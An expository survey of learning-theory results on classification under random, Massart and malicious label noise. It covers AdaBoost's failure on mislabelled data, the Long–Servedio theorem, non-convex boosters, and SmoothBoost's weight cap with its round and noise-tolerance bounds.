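Random classification noise is much easier to handle than adversarial noise. Blanc and colleagues recall that simple modifications let many efficient algorithms reach any desired accuracy at any fixed noise rate below one half. This is possible because random noise weakens every correlation with the labels by the same factor. If the presence of a word has a correlation of 0.5 with the true label, flipping 20% of labels at random lowers the correlation to 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.3. A learner that knows the noise rate can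 divide by 0.6 to recover the original value.

Under Massart noise, the factor is 1 − 2η(x), which is always positive but varies from point to point in a way the learner does not know. Under adversarial label noise, it can be zero or negative on part of the data.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe Massart noise as the work of an adversary who receives a random fraction η of the examples. The adversary decides whether to flip each of their labels but cannot choose which examples it receives.

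For decades, no one knew whether halfspaces could be learned efficiently under Massart noise. In 2019, Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, which finds a rule with a noisy error of at most η + ε, where η is the cap on the flip probabilities. They used a convex loss called LeakyReLU, which on a single example equals (1 − η)|w·x| if w gets the label wrong and −η|w·x| if w gets it right.

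Suppose the flip probability is capped at 20%, and a point with |w·x| = 0.5 has its label flipped with probability 10%. The average loss at that point is (0.1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = −0.05 if w agrees with the true label and (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.35 if it disagrees. Because no point's flip probability exceeds the cap, the true halfspace has an average loss of zero or less at every point. The loss is convex, so it is easy to find some w with a low total loss.

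The factor |w·x| gives mistakes near the boundary of w little weight in the loss, so a low total loss does not ensure a low error everywhere. The 2019 algorithm therefore uses w only in a region where its error is at most η + ε, and trains a new halfspace for the remaining points. The final rule is a collection of halfspaces, each applied in its own region. A 2020 algorithm by Sitan Chen, Frederic Koehler, Ankur Moitra and Morris Yau returns a single halfspace with the same guarantee.

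### The cost of learning with a margin

Both algorithms need about 1/ε³ examples in total. They have to examine regions that may hold as little as a fraction ε of the distribution, and estimating the loss in such a region takes about 1/ε² examples from inside it. The algorithms in two papers from 2025 avoid this by using all the data at every step.

Dividing the LeakyReLU loss by |w·x| makes mistakes near the boundary count as much as any others, but the loss is no longer convex. In *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) keep the loss convex by dividing instead by each example's distance from the previous weight vector's boundary, which stays fixed during each step. They also replace any distance below γ/2 with γ/2, so that no single example dominates.

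Chandrasekaran and colleagues' algorithm, the Perspectron, processes one example at a time. It moves w in the direction of yx, by an amount proportional to (1 − η)/(|w·x| + γ) if w gets the label wrong and η/(|w·x| + γ) if w gets it right. If the cap η is 20%, a wrong prediction has four times the effect of a right one at the same distance from the boundary. The effects therefore cancel on average where 20% of the labels contradict w. Where more than 20% do, the wrong predictions outweigh the right ones and move w towards the opposite answer.

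The table compares sample sizes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The first row assumes a cap well below one half. "Optimum" means the noisy error of the true halfspace.

| Method | Noise | Noisy error | Examples | At γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing time | Massart | optimum + ε | 1/(γ²ε) | 2,000 |
| Best efficient algorithms for random noise | Random | η + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |
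| Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos | Massart | η + ε | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion |
| Chen, Koehler, Moitra and Yau | Massart | η + ε | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million |
| Diakonikolas and Zarifis | Massart | η + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Massart | η + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |

For data in d dimensions, the 2025 method of Diakonikolas and Zarifis takes about d/(γ²ε³) steps. The Perspectron, also from 2025, takes about d/(γ²ε⁴), which is 20 times as many at ε = 0.05. Both papers cite evidence that efficient algorithms need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², even under random noise. They quote different dependences on γ for this lower bound, so it is less clear how close the algorithms are to the best possible when the margin is small.

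### What an error of η + ε is worth

Learning under Massart noise requires no more examples than learning under random noise, but the same bound on noisy error gives a weaker bound on clean error. Under random noise at rate η, a rule with a noisy error of η + ε has a clean error of at most ε/(1 − 2η). More data can make this bound as small as we like.

Under Massart noise, the true halfspace's error on the noisy labels may be far below η, the cap on the probability that a label is flipped. Where a rule is wrong, the noisy label differs from its prediction with probability at least 1 − η, so a rule with noisy error η + ε has a clean error of at most (η + ε)/(1 − η). With η = 5% and ε = 1%, this bound is 6.3%, and more data cannot bring it below 5.3%.

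With a cap of 40%, the guarantee can be worthless. Suppose that 125 of the 400 spam emails in the running example each have a 40% chance of a false label, and that all other labels are correct. On average, 350 of the 1,000 emails are labelled "spam", and the true halfspace disagrees with 50 labels. A filter that calls every email genuine disagrees with 350 labels, or 35%, so it meets the guarantee without catching any spam.

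Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) point out this gap between η + ε and the optimum, and note that earlier work had proved the optimum hard for statistical query algorithms to reach. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite three papers as strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an error below η. Much of this evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, a class that includes the Perspectron, so an algorithm outside that class might still do better.

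## Why does ordinary boosting fail on mislabelled data?

Efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces under random classification noise at any fixed rate below one half. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, can fail under this noise even when only a few labels are wrong, without an adversary choosing which ones.

### How AdaBoost reweights a false label

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, starts with equal weights on all training examples. As Schapire (2002) explains in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, it adjusts these weights after every round. If the latest weak rule has weighted error e, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example the rule gets wrong by √((1 − e)/e) and divides the weight of each example it gets right by the same factor. It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. In the final vote, AdaBoost multiplies the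 rule's vote by ½ ln((1 − e)/e).

When a weak rule has a weighted error of 0.4, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example the rule gets wrong by √1.5, or about 1.22, and divides the weight of each example it gets right by the same factor. The weight of an example that the rules always get wrong therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 per round relative to one that they always get right. Suppose a spam email has the false label "genuine", and ten such rules in a row correctly call it spam. AdaBoost treats these ten correct answers as mistakes, so the email ends up with about 58 times the weight of an email whose label all ten rules matched.

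The update also gives the examples that the latest rule missed exactly half of the total weight, whatever the rule's error was. If that rule classifies every email correctly, it disagrees only with the false labels, so 50 falsely labelled emails among 1,000 now weigh as much as the other 950 together. The perfect rule then has an error of one half on the reweighted data, no better than guessing, so the weak learner has to return a different rule.

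### Dietterich's experiments

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) measured how much mislabelled data harms boosting. A decision tree classifies an object through a series of questions about it. Dietterich compared three ways of growing many trees with C4.5, a standard tree-growing program, and combined the trees by vote. AdaBoost reweighted the data between trees. Bagging grew each tree on a random resample of the data, which leaves out about 37% of the examples on average. Randomised C4.5 used all the data but picked each question at random from the 20 best candidates.

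On 33 public data sets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 and never significantly worse. Dietterich then took nine of the data sets and replaced the labels of 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples with randomly chosen wrong ones. The table shows the number of data sets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

| Added noise | AdaBoost against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomised trees |
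|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 ties | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 ties | 6 better, 1 worse, 2 ties |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 ties | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 ties | 0 better, 5 worse, 4 ties |

Five per cent noise eliminated AdaBoost's lead. Dietterich warns that his significance test finds differences too often, and he chose the nine data sets because the methods already differed on them. He also added the noise before splitting off the test data, so these comparisons measure error against noisy labels. Even so, AdaBoost's change from five wins and no losses against bagging to no wins and six losses is hard to attribute to the test.

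Dietterich also tracked the weights on a medical data set in which 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20%) had false labels. Those examples' share of the total weight quickly rose to about one half, which is the share the update rule would give them if every tree disagreed with exactly the false labels.

These results are more than 25 years old and concern one tree-growing program, but they suggest that bagging is the safer choice when labels are doubtful. On ordinary data, bagging often loses little accuracy. In *A Comparison of Decision Tree Ensemble Creation Techniques*, Banfield, Hall and colleagues compared bagging with seven other methods on 57 data sets. The best method was significantly more accurate than bagging on only eight of them.

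### The Long–Servedio theorem

People often blamed these failures on AdaBoost's fast-growing weights, and several later boosters used weights that grow more slowly. Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that this change alone does not prevent the failures.

Let F(x) be the weighted vote on example x, so that yF(x) is positive when the vote agrees with the label y. AdaBoost chooses its voting strengths to reduce the average of e^(−yF(x)) over the training data. Other boosters replace this exponential with another "potential" φ(yF(x)). LogitBoost, for example, uses ln(1 + e^(−yF(x))), which for large mistakes grows only in proportion to their size. Long and Servedio consider every potential φ that is convex, never increases, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approaches zero as yF(x) grows.

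For each such potential and each noise rate η between 0 and one half, there is a set of four examples that some vote over the base rules classifies correctly with a margin γ > 0. But when random noise at rate η corrupts the labels, the vote with the lowest average potential misclassifies two of the four. More data cannot help, because the result holds even when the booster has the exact noisy distribution.

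The four examples are points in the plane, all with the true label +1. Long and Servedio call (1, 0) the large-margin example, (γ, 5γ) the puller, and the two copies of (γ, −γ) the penalisers. The two base rules, h₁(x) = x₁ and h₂(x) = x₂, return the coordinates, and h₁ alone classifies every point correctly.

With 10% noise and γ = 0.05, AdaBoost's average potential at a point with score s is 0.9e^(−s) + 0.1e^s, which is lowest at s = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. A vote that uses only h₁ cannot give every point this score. h₁ would need a strength of 22 to raise the penalisers' scores to 1.1, and every falsely labelled copy of the large-margin example would then have a potential of about 3.5 billion. The large-margin example therefore keeps the strength of h₁ near 1.3, which leaves the other three points with scores close to zero.

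Only adding some of h₂ can lower the potential further. Each unit of h₂ raises the puller's score by 0.25 and lowers each penaliser's score by only 0.05. The table compares the best vote that uses h₁ alone with the best vote overall.

| Example | Score with 1.28h₁ | Average potential | Score with 1.27h₁ + 2.01h₂ | Average potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin, (1, 0) | 1.28 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.61 |
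| Puller, (0.05, 0.25) | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Each penaliser, (0.05, −0.05) | 0.06 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 1.03 |
| Average over all four | | 0.87 | | 0.84 |

The second vote has the lower average potential, but its negative scores misclassify both penalisers. It also disagrees with half of the noisy labels, while h₁ disagrees with only 10% of them. Choosing between the two by the number of disagreements would therefore give the correct rule, h₁, but choosing by the potential, a convex substitute for that number, gives the wrong one.

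Long and Servedio show that, for a general potential, there is some γ below 1/6 for which the minimum is at a vote that gives h₂ slightly more weight than h₁. Any such vote gives the penalisers a negative score.

This failure occurs only when the margin is small enough for the given noise rate. With γ = 0.1 instead of 0.05, AdaBoost's best vote at 10% noise classifies all four points correctly. The theorem shows that no convex booster can tolerate the same nonzero noise rate at every margin, but Long and Servedio point out that boosting could still tolerate a noise rate that depends on the margin. Servedio's SmoothBoost has a guarantee of that kind, even against malicious noise.

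Base rules in practice usually output only yes or no. The proof does not cover this case, so Long and Servedio tested it by experiment. They gave each example 21 features with values +1 or −1, and a majority of the features always matched the true label. A quarter of the examples were large-margin examples, with all 21 features correct. In another quarter, the pullers, only the first 11 features were correct. The remaining half were penalisers, with five of the first 11 features and six of the last 10 correct. A vote that relies on the first 11 features therefore fails on the penalisers. With 10% noise, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost and 30% for LogitBoost.

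### Early stopping and limits on the vote

Practitioners often stop boosting after a few rounds to keep it from fitting the false labels. Long and Servedio show that this does not always help. They rotate the four points around the origin until the wrong vote lies exactly along one of the two base rules. The booster then picks this rule and reaches the bad minimum in the first round, so stopping early cannot prevent the failure.

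Another common remedy, regularisation, caps the total strength of the votes at some value C. On the four unrotated points above, with C = 1, the vote that minimises AdaBoost's potential puts all its strength on h₁ and classifies every point correctly, because the cap keeps the penalty from the false labels on the large-margin example small.

Long and Servedio therefore needed different data to make regularised boosting fail. They use two positive examples, (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), and give the first slightly more weight. Equal votes for h₁ and h₂ classify both correctly. But if γ is tiny compared with 1/C, all scores are so close to zero that the potential is nearly linear. Raising a score that is already positive then reduces the potential about as much as raising a negative one. The booster puts all its voting weight on h₁, which reduces the total potential slightly more than h₂ would, and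 misclassifies the second example.

This is weaker evidence against regularisation than it may seem, because the same booster would fail on these two points even if every label were correct. The cap is too tight for such a thin margin. The theorem also covers only a C fixed before the data arrive, whereas a practitioner would try several values and keep the one with the fewest errors on held-out data. Random noise does not change how rules rank by error, so the held-out labels could be noisy too. Long and Servedio suspect that adapting C to the data does not give noise tolerance either, but they left the question open.

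### Boosters that give up on some examples

The theorem does not apply to non-convex potentials. Freund had already designed one in 1995 for an algorithm called boost-by-majority, which fixes the number of rounds in advance. The potential estimates the chance that the final vote will misclassify an example, and an example's weight reflects how much one more correct answer would change that chance. An example that is six votes behind with five rounds left can no longer be classified correctly, so its weight is zero, whereas AdaBoost would give it more weight than ever.

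Boost-by-majority gives every rule an equal vote, regardless of its accuracy. *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* (Freund, 2001) removed this restriction by letting each round make an infinitesimally small contribution. The resulting algorithm is called BrownBoost because the equations of Brownian motion describe this limit. The user sets a target error, which is roughly the fraction of examples that BrownBoost may abandon. As the target approaches zero, BrownBoost turns into AdaBoost, so in this sense AdaBoost is the version for data without false labels.

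*A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) introduced a successor, RobustBoost, which also tries to give the remaining examples a positive margin. On the 21-feature problem with 10% noise, clean error on the training examples was 24.3% for AdaBoost, 22.6% for LogitBoost and 5.5% for RobustBoost. With a margin goal of 0.2, RobustBoost's error was 0.9%.

*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) repeated the comparison at higher noise rates and measured clean error on fresh examples. In each cell, the first number is for the original problem and the second is for a version with a wider margin.

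| Noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23%, 2% | 22%, 0% | 0%, 1% | 1%, 0% |
| 20% | 23%, 6% | 23%, 4% | 3%, 2% | 5%, 1% |
| 30% | 24%, 12% | 24%, 11% | 9%, 4% | 12%, 3% |

The wider margin helps the convex boosters a great deal, as expected from the theorem. The non-convex boosters do much better than the convex ones at the thin margin, but they also lose accuracy as the noise increases.

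The non-convex boosters BrownBoost and RobustBoost also depend on a well-chosen target error. At 10% noise, Cheamanunkul and colleagues found that both ended with a clean training error of 40% when the target was 8%. With a target of 12%, the error fell to 14% for BrownBoost and zero for RobustBoost. Since users rarely know the noise rate, the researchers propose starting with a target of zero and raising it slightly whenever the algorithm gets stuck.

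On real data, the advantage was smaller. One test used satellite images, which were also among Dietterich's nine noisy data sets, and scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With 1,126 training examples, 20% noise lowered AdaBoost's score from 0.976 to 0.946 and BrownBoost's from 0.977 to 0.961. AdaBoost's loss is modest, but it partly confirms Dietterich's result with a different measure. Freund designed the non-convex boosters and took part in both comparisons. These comparisons are experiments, so they do not prove noise tolerance.

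### Is the linear vote to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that boosting fails on Long and Servedio's data because it is restricted to linear votes, not because of the convex potential or the boosting procedure. In the four-point example, a rule that could choose its score freely at each point would set every score to 1.1. This would classify every point correctly and give an average potential of 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the best linear vote.

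Mansour and colleagues built a convex booster called ModaBoost that can learn linear votes, decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules. On the four points, ModaBoost with linear votes does no better than guessing when γ is small, but with trees or nearest neighbours it finds the right answer at every noise rate they tried. They explain that a tree resists the noise because each leaf keeps the same majority answer. If a fraction p of the examples at a leaf are truly positive, random noise at rate η changes the observed fraction to η + (1 − 2η)p, which is on the same side of one half as p.

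The argument is right about one condition the failure requires, and Long and Servedio had acknowledged it in their own paper. They noted that an algorithm free to choose any function could give all errors the same penalty. They also cited boosters that arrange the base rules in a branching program, a kind of flowchart whose paths can merge, and that provably tolerate random noise at any rate below one half.

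The four points are a very easy test of richer classes, though, because they all have the label +1, so a tree with a single leaf solves the problem. The 21-feature version would be harder, since half its examples are negative and the correct rule is a majority of all the features, but Mansour and colleagues report no experiment on it. Their bound on the number of rounds is also exponentially larger for trees than for linear votes.

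They also do not analyse how well the learned rules generalise, because the booster in their setting trains on the whole distribution. The argument about leaves requires enough examples at each leaf for the majority label to be reliable. If 20% of labels are false and a leaf holds three spam emails, the majority label is wrong about 10% of the time. If the leaf holds only one, the label is wrong 20% of the time.

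Dietterich's boosted trees were far more flexible than a linear vote over two coordinates, yet at 20% noise they did worse than a single tree on six of nine data sets. A richer class alone therefore does not protect boosting when data are limited. This does not contradict ModaBoost's guarantee, because ModaBoost grows one tree instead of a weighted vote of many. On Long and Servedio's data, as Freund emphasises, the booster underfits and cannot match the training labels as well as the true rule does. A richer class removes that obstacle but also makes it easier to fit the false labels.

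## How does smooth boosting limit the influence of malicious examples?

AdaBoost puts no limit on the weight of a single example, so a few false labels can dominate the data that the weak learner receives. A smooth booster sets such a limit. For a chosen κ between 0 and 1, it never lets any of the m training examples weigh more than 1/(κm). If a fraction η of the examples is corrupt, their total weight is therefore at most

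ηm × 1/(κm) = η/κ.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 training emails are forgeries with false labels, so η = 1%, and take κ = 0.05. Smooth boosting then gives no email more than 1/50 of the total weight, so the ten forgeries together get at most 20%, while AdaBoost could give them half. The cap protects the weak learner only if η is well below κ. With 50 forgeries and the same κ, the bound is 100%, so the cap gives no protection.

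A weak learner that tolerates a noise rate q can therefore work inside a smooth booster on data with a noise rate of up to κq. In Servedio's example, the weak learner tolerates 10% noise and the data set has 1% noise. If the booster lets an example weigh 20/m, the weak learner may receive data with 20% noise, while a cap of 10/m keeps the noise at 10% or less. The booster's final error on the training labels is about κ, so halving the error also halves the noise rate it can tolerate. Blanc and colleagues show that the same trade-off holds for nasty noise.

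### The SmoothBoost algorithm

Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, takes three numbers: the advantage a that the weak learner guarantees, a margin θ that the final vote should reach on most examples, and κ. The weak rules may return any value between −1 and 1, such as 0.3 for "probably spam". The error of a rule h on one example is ½|h(x) − y|, which is 0 if the answer is fully correct, 1 if it is fully wrong, and ½ if the rule is undecided and returns 0.

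Each example has a running score N, which starts at 0, and a weight, which starts at 1. In every round, SmoothBoost does the following:

1. It divides all weights by their total and passes the weighted sample to the weak learner.
2. The weak learner returns a rule h with a weighted error of at most ½ − a.
3. SmoothBoost adds y h(x) − θ to the score of each example.
4. It sets an example's weight to 1 if the score N is negative, and to (1 − a)^(N/2) otherwise.

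SmoothBoost stops when the total weight falls below κm. The final classifier outputs the sign of f(x), the unweighted average of all the rules.

With a = 0.1 and θ = 0.048, an email that ten yes-or-no rules in a row classify correctly has a score of 9.5 and a weight of 0.61. An email that all ten get wrong has a score of −10.5, but its weight is still 1, which is 1.65 times the weight of the first email. With ten rules of the same accuracy, AdaBoost would give the misclassified email 58 times the weight of the correctly classified one.

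The ratio between two emails' weights can become large in SmoothBoost too. After 100 correct answers, an email's weight is below 0.007, about 1/150 of the weight of an email that the rules always get wrong. But by the time most emails have such low weights, the total weight has fallen below κm and the algorithm has stopped.

SmoothBoost is smooth because no example's share of the total weight can exceed 1/(κm). Each weight is at most 1, and the total is at least κm in every round that takes place.

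The margin guarantee also follows from the stopping rule. After T rounds, an example's score is T(y f(x) − θ), where y f(x) is its margin in the final vote. If the margin is θ or less, the score is zero or negative, so the example's weight is 1. The total weight is below κm at the end, so fewer than κm examples can have a weight of 1. With 1,000 emails and κ = 0.05, the final vote therefore has a margin above θ on more than 950 training labels and contradicts fewer than 50.

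### How many rounds SmoothBoost takes

Servedio proves that with θ = a/(2 + a), SmoothBoost stops after fewer than

T = 2/(κa²√(1 − a))

rounds, provided the weak learner always delivers its advantage. The proof measures one quantity in two ways. Let an example earn a credit of y h(x) times its weight in each round, so that correct answers earn positive credit and wrong answers negative credit.

A rule with weighted error ½ − a has an average credit of 2a per unit of weight. The total credit over all rounds is therefore at least 2aS, where S is the sum of all the weights in those rounds.

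The upper bound comes from tracking one example's score as it rises and falls. Apart from a small θ term, each round's credit is the change in the score times the current weight. When the score rises through some range and later falls back through it, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, because the weight depends only on the score. The cancellation is not exact, because the weight stays fixed during a round while the score moves. But the scores at the start of the two rounds differ by at most 2, so the smaller weight is at least 1 − a times the larger. Servedio shows that these imbalances and the θ terms together add at most aS to the total credit.

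What remains is each example's net climb from zero to its final score. The weight shrinks geometrically as the score climbs, so this part is worth less than 2/(a√(1 − a)) per example, however high the score goes. Putting the two bounds together gives

2aS < aS + 2m/(a√(1 − a)).

S is at least κmT because the total weight is at least κm in each of the T rounds. Substituting this gives the bound on T.

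With a = 0.1, the net climb amounts to at most about 21 units of credit per example, or 21,000 for 1,000 emails. With κ = 0.05, each round uses up at least 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, so the run ends within about 4,200 rounds. AdaBoost's training error after T rounds is at most e^(−2Ta²), which falls below 5% after 150 rounds. SmoothBoost's bound is 28 times as high, although its early rounds use up far more than 5 units each because the total weight starts at 1,000. The margin requirement accounts for part of SmoothBoost's bound. Servedio notes that setting θ = 0 lowers the bound to roughly 4/(3κa²), or 2,700 rounds.

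### A weak learner that averages

SmoothBoost still needs a weak learner that beats guessing on partly corrupt data. For halfspaces, Servedio uses a simple learner that multiplies each example x by its label y, takes the weighted average z of the results, and returns the rule h(x) = z·x/|z|.

Multiplying by the label moves every clean example to the positive side of the true hyperplane. If u is the unit vector perpendicular to that hyperplane, each clean yx lies at least γ along u, so their average does too. A forgery can lie anywhere in the unit ball, so at worst it lies at −1 along u. If forgeries hold a share q of the weight, then

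z·u ≥ (1 − q)γ − q.

When q is at most γ/4, the right-hand side is at least γ/2, and so is |z|, because |z| ≥ z·u. The average of y h(x) over the weighted sample equals |z|, so the weighted error of h is ½ − |z|/2, which is at most ½ − γ/4. The weak learner therefore has an advantage of at least γ/4, measured on all the labels it receives, including the false ones. If γ = 0.1, it tolerates forgeries with up to 2.5% of the weight and has an advantage of at least 2.5 percentage points.

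Averaging fails completely when forgeries make up γ/(1 + γ) of the examples, or one-eleventh for γ = 0.1. Suppose the clean examples average exactly 0.1 along u and zero in every other direction. They contribute 10/11 × 0.1 = 1/11 to z. The adversary can put all its forgeries at −1 along u, where they contribute −1/11, so z is zero.

### The guarantee for halfspaces

To learn a halfspace with clean error ε, Servedio runs SmoothBoost with κ = ε/4 and a = γ/4. The weak learner works as long as malicious examples hold at most γ/4 of the weight in every round. SmoothBoost's cap on each example's weight ensures this if malicious examples make up at most κγ/4 = εγ/16 of the sample. Because their number varies by chance, Servedio assumes a noise rate of at most half that limit, εγ/32. A sample of (96/(εγ)) ln(2/δ) examples is then large enough that malicious examples are unlikely to exceed the limit.

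With ε = γ = 0.1, the tolerable noise rate is 0.01/32, or about 0.03%. In a sample of 100,000 emails, the adversary controls about 31 on average and almost certainly no more than 62. No single email can have more than 1/2,500 of the total weight, so 62 malicious emails account for less than 2.5% of it. SmoothBoost may need up to 130,000 rounds because the advantage is small.

The final vote falls short of the margin θ on fewer than κm examples. Even if all of these are clean and only half of the sample is, they make up at most ε/2 of the clean data. The rule must also do as well on fresh emails. An average of linear rules is linear, so the final classifier is a single halfspace. For halfspaces that achieve a margin on most of the sample, a theorem by Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor gives a bound on the error on fresh data that does not depend on the number of coordinates. SmoothBoost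 aims for a margin, and not just for few mistakes, so that this theorem applies. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of examples needed is 1/(εγ)², or 10,000 at ε = γ = 0.1.

The proof uses only the number of malicious examples in the sample, not how or when the adversary chose them. Servedio points out that the guarantee therefore also holds under strong malicious noise, where the adversary sees the entire sample before choosing the malicious examples.

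A noise rate of 0.03% is about 1/290 of the 9.1% limit that applies to every learner at ε = 0.1. Most of this gap comes from loose constants in the proof. If κ could be as large as ε, and the weak learner could tolerate malicious examples right up to the share at which averaging fails, the tolerable rate would be εγ/(1 + γ), or 0.9%. The remaining factor of 10 comes from the margin, and better constants can't remove it as long as the weak learner is a plain average. Long and Servedio later used a stronger weak learner, but it improves the rate only by a factor of order √log(1/γ).

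### Why the Perceptron tolerates the same amount of noise

The Perceptron algorithm tolerates the same order of noise without boosting. It starts with the weight vector w = 0 and processes the examples one at a time. Whenever the sign of w·x differs from the label y, it adds yx to w.

Suppose the Perceptron makes M mistakes, K of them on forgeries. Each mistake on a clean example moves w at least γ further along u, and each one on a forgery sets it back by at most 1. At the end, w·u is therefore at least (M − K)γ − K. On the other hand, w can't grow quickly. Each correction adds a vector that doesn't point in the direction of w, so |w|² grows by at most 1 per mistake, and |w| is at most √M. Since w·u can't exceed |w|,

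(M − K)γ − K ≤ √M, which implies M ≤ 1/γ² + 2K(1 + γ)/γ.

For γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 + 22K mistakes, where K is the number of forgeries. The 100 is negligible over a long run of examples, but each forgery can add up to 22 mistakes. If a fraction η of the examples are forged, the long-run error rate is at most 22η, which is below ε = 0.1 if η is below 0.45%.

A theorem by Peter Auer and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, which Servedio quotes, converts such a mistake bound into a guarantee for PAC learning. If each malicious example causes at most B extra mistakes, the resulting learner tolerates a noise rate of ε/(2B). With B = 22, this is 0.23%, about seven times SmoothBoost's 0.03%, but the two rates differ only in their constants, since both are proportional to εγ for small margins. The factor γ appears in both proofs because a clean example may point in the right direction by only γ, while a malicious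 one can point in the wrong direction by 1, so one malicious example can cancel the effect of 1/γ clean ones.

For this one problem, boosting achieves nothing that the Perceptron couldn't, but smooth boosting works with any noise-tolerant weak learner. Servedio uses it to build a family of algorithms in which the weak learner forms its weight vector by raising each coordinate of the average z to the power p − 1, keeping the coordinate's sign. With p = 2, the weight vector is the plain average. As p grows, the largest coordinates dominate, and in the limit the weak rule depends only on the word with the strongest correlation with the labels. These algorithms match the Winnow algorithm, a relative of the Perceptron that suits data with many irrelevant features.

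The choice of p can greatly affect how much noise is tolerable. Suppose a filter records whether each of 10,000 words is present (+1) or absent (−1), and an email is spam if it contains at least three of five particular words. Scaled to the unit ball, this target has a margin of only 0.0045, so at ε = 0.1 the plain average tolerates 0.0014% noise. In the limit of large p, the relevant margin is one-fifth, because the target depends on only five words. The tolerable rate is then 0.06%, about 45 times as high.

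### No booster can be much smoother

A lower cap on the weights would let a booster tolerate more malicious noise, but Servedio proves that no booster can lower the cap by more than a constant factor. His proof shows that such a booster would exceed the general limit on how much malicious noise a learner can tolerate.

Suppose a booster had the same accuracy guarantee as SmoothBoost but kept every weight below 1/(64κm). Consider a learning problem with four points, (±1, ±1), and two possible targets, the sign of the first coordinate and the sign of the second. The margin is 1 when measured in the way that suits large p, so the weak learner tolerates malicious examples with a quarter of the weight and has an advantage of ¼.

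Let the noise rate be 2ε and set κ = ε/4. With high probability, at most a fraction 4ε of the sample is corrupt. Each example has weight at most 1/(16εm), so the corrupt examples have at most 4ε/(16ε) = ¼ of the total weight. The weak learner therefore succeeds in every round, and the booster returns a rule with a clean error of at most ε. But no algorithm can learn these two targets to that accuracy when the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. Since 2ε is above that threshold, the supposed booster can't exist.

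For boosters that output a vote of their weak rules, a direct argument gives a tighter constant. Suppose the weak learner always returns the same rule, whatever the weights, and that rule is wrong on 51 of 1,000 emails. If no email can have a weight of 0.4/51 (about 1/128) or more, the rule's weighted error is always below 40%, so a weak learner with advantage 0.1 is allowed to return it every time. A vote among copies of the rule makes the same 51 mistakes, so the booster misses a target error of 5%. To guarantee that target, a booster must therefore be able to give a single email a weight of at least about 1/128. SmoothBoost's cap of 1/50 is within a factor of 2.6 of this minimum.

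### Hard-core sets

Smooth boosting also has an origin in complexity theory, the study of how hard functions are to compute. SmoothBoost is modelled on an algorithm from Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 paper on circuits, which are networks of logic gates.

Suppose that every circuit with at most s gates gets a function wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Different circuits may fail on different inputs, but Impagliazzo proved that there is a single "hard-core set", containing a fixed share of all inputs, on which every sufficiently small circuit is right at best slightly more than half the time. *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography* (2015) notes that Impagliazzo's set was smaller than it could have been, and that Thomas Holenstein obtained the best possible size in 2005.

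Adam Klivans and Servedio observed in 1999 that smooth boosting can prove this theorem by contradiction. If there were no hard-core set, every large set of inputs would have some small circuit with advantage a on it. The uniform distribution over a large set is smooth, so these circuits would serve as the outputs of a weak learner for smooth distributions. A smooth booster could combine about 1/a² of them into a circuit that is right on more than 99% of all inputs. If the combined circuit has fewer than s gates, this contradicts the theorem's assumption.

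The small circuits in this argument can have only about a²s gates, because their combination must have fewer than s gates. With a = 0.1, the theorem covers only circuits about a hundredth of the original size. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, proved that this loss comes from the functions themselves, not from a weakness in the proof.

The proof starts with a simpler measure of difficulty, the number of input bits a rule has to read. A rule that reads only half of k bits predicts their majority correctly on less than 80% of inputs. Yet on any set that contains a fixed share of the inputs, a single bit predicts the majority with an advantage of order 1/√k. If this advantage is a, reading about a²k bits is enough for a weak advantage on every such set, while high accuracy requires reading a number of bits proportional to k. Most of the proof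 transfers this result from bits to gates.

### Other smooth boosters

Impagliazzo's algorithm already capped the weights at 1/(κm), but it gives no margin, and its bound on the number of rounds is of order 1/(κ²a²). In *MadaBoost*, Watanabe and Domingo found that a small change to AdaBoost is enough to limit the weights. Their algorithm updates the weights as AdaBoost does but never lets an example's weight rise above its initial value.

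The cap also lets MadaBoost use fresh examples in every round instead of one fixed sample. It can draw an email at random and keep it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the cap. There is no obvious way to do this with AdaBoost, because its weights have no upper limit.

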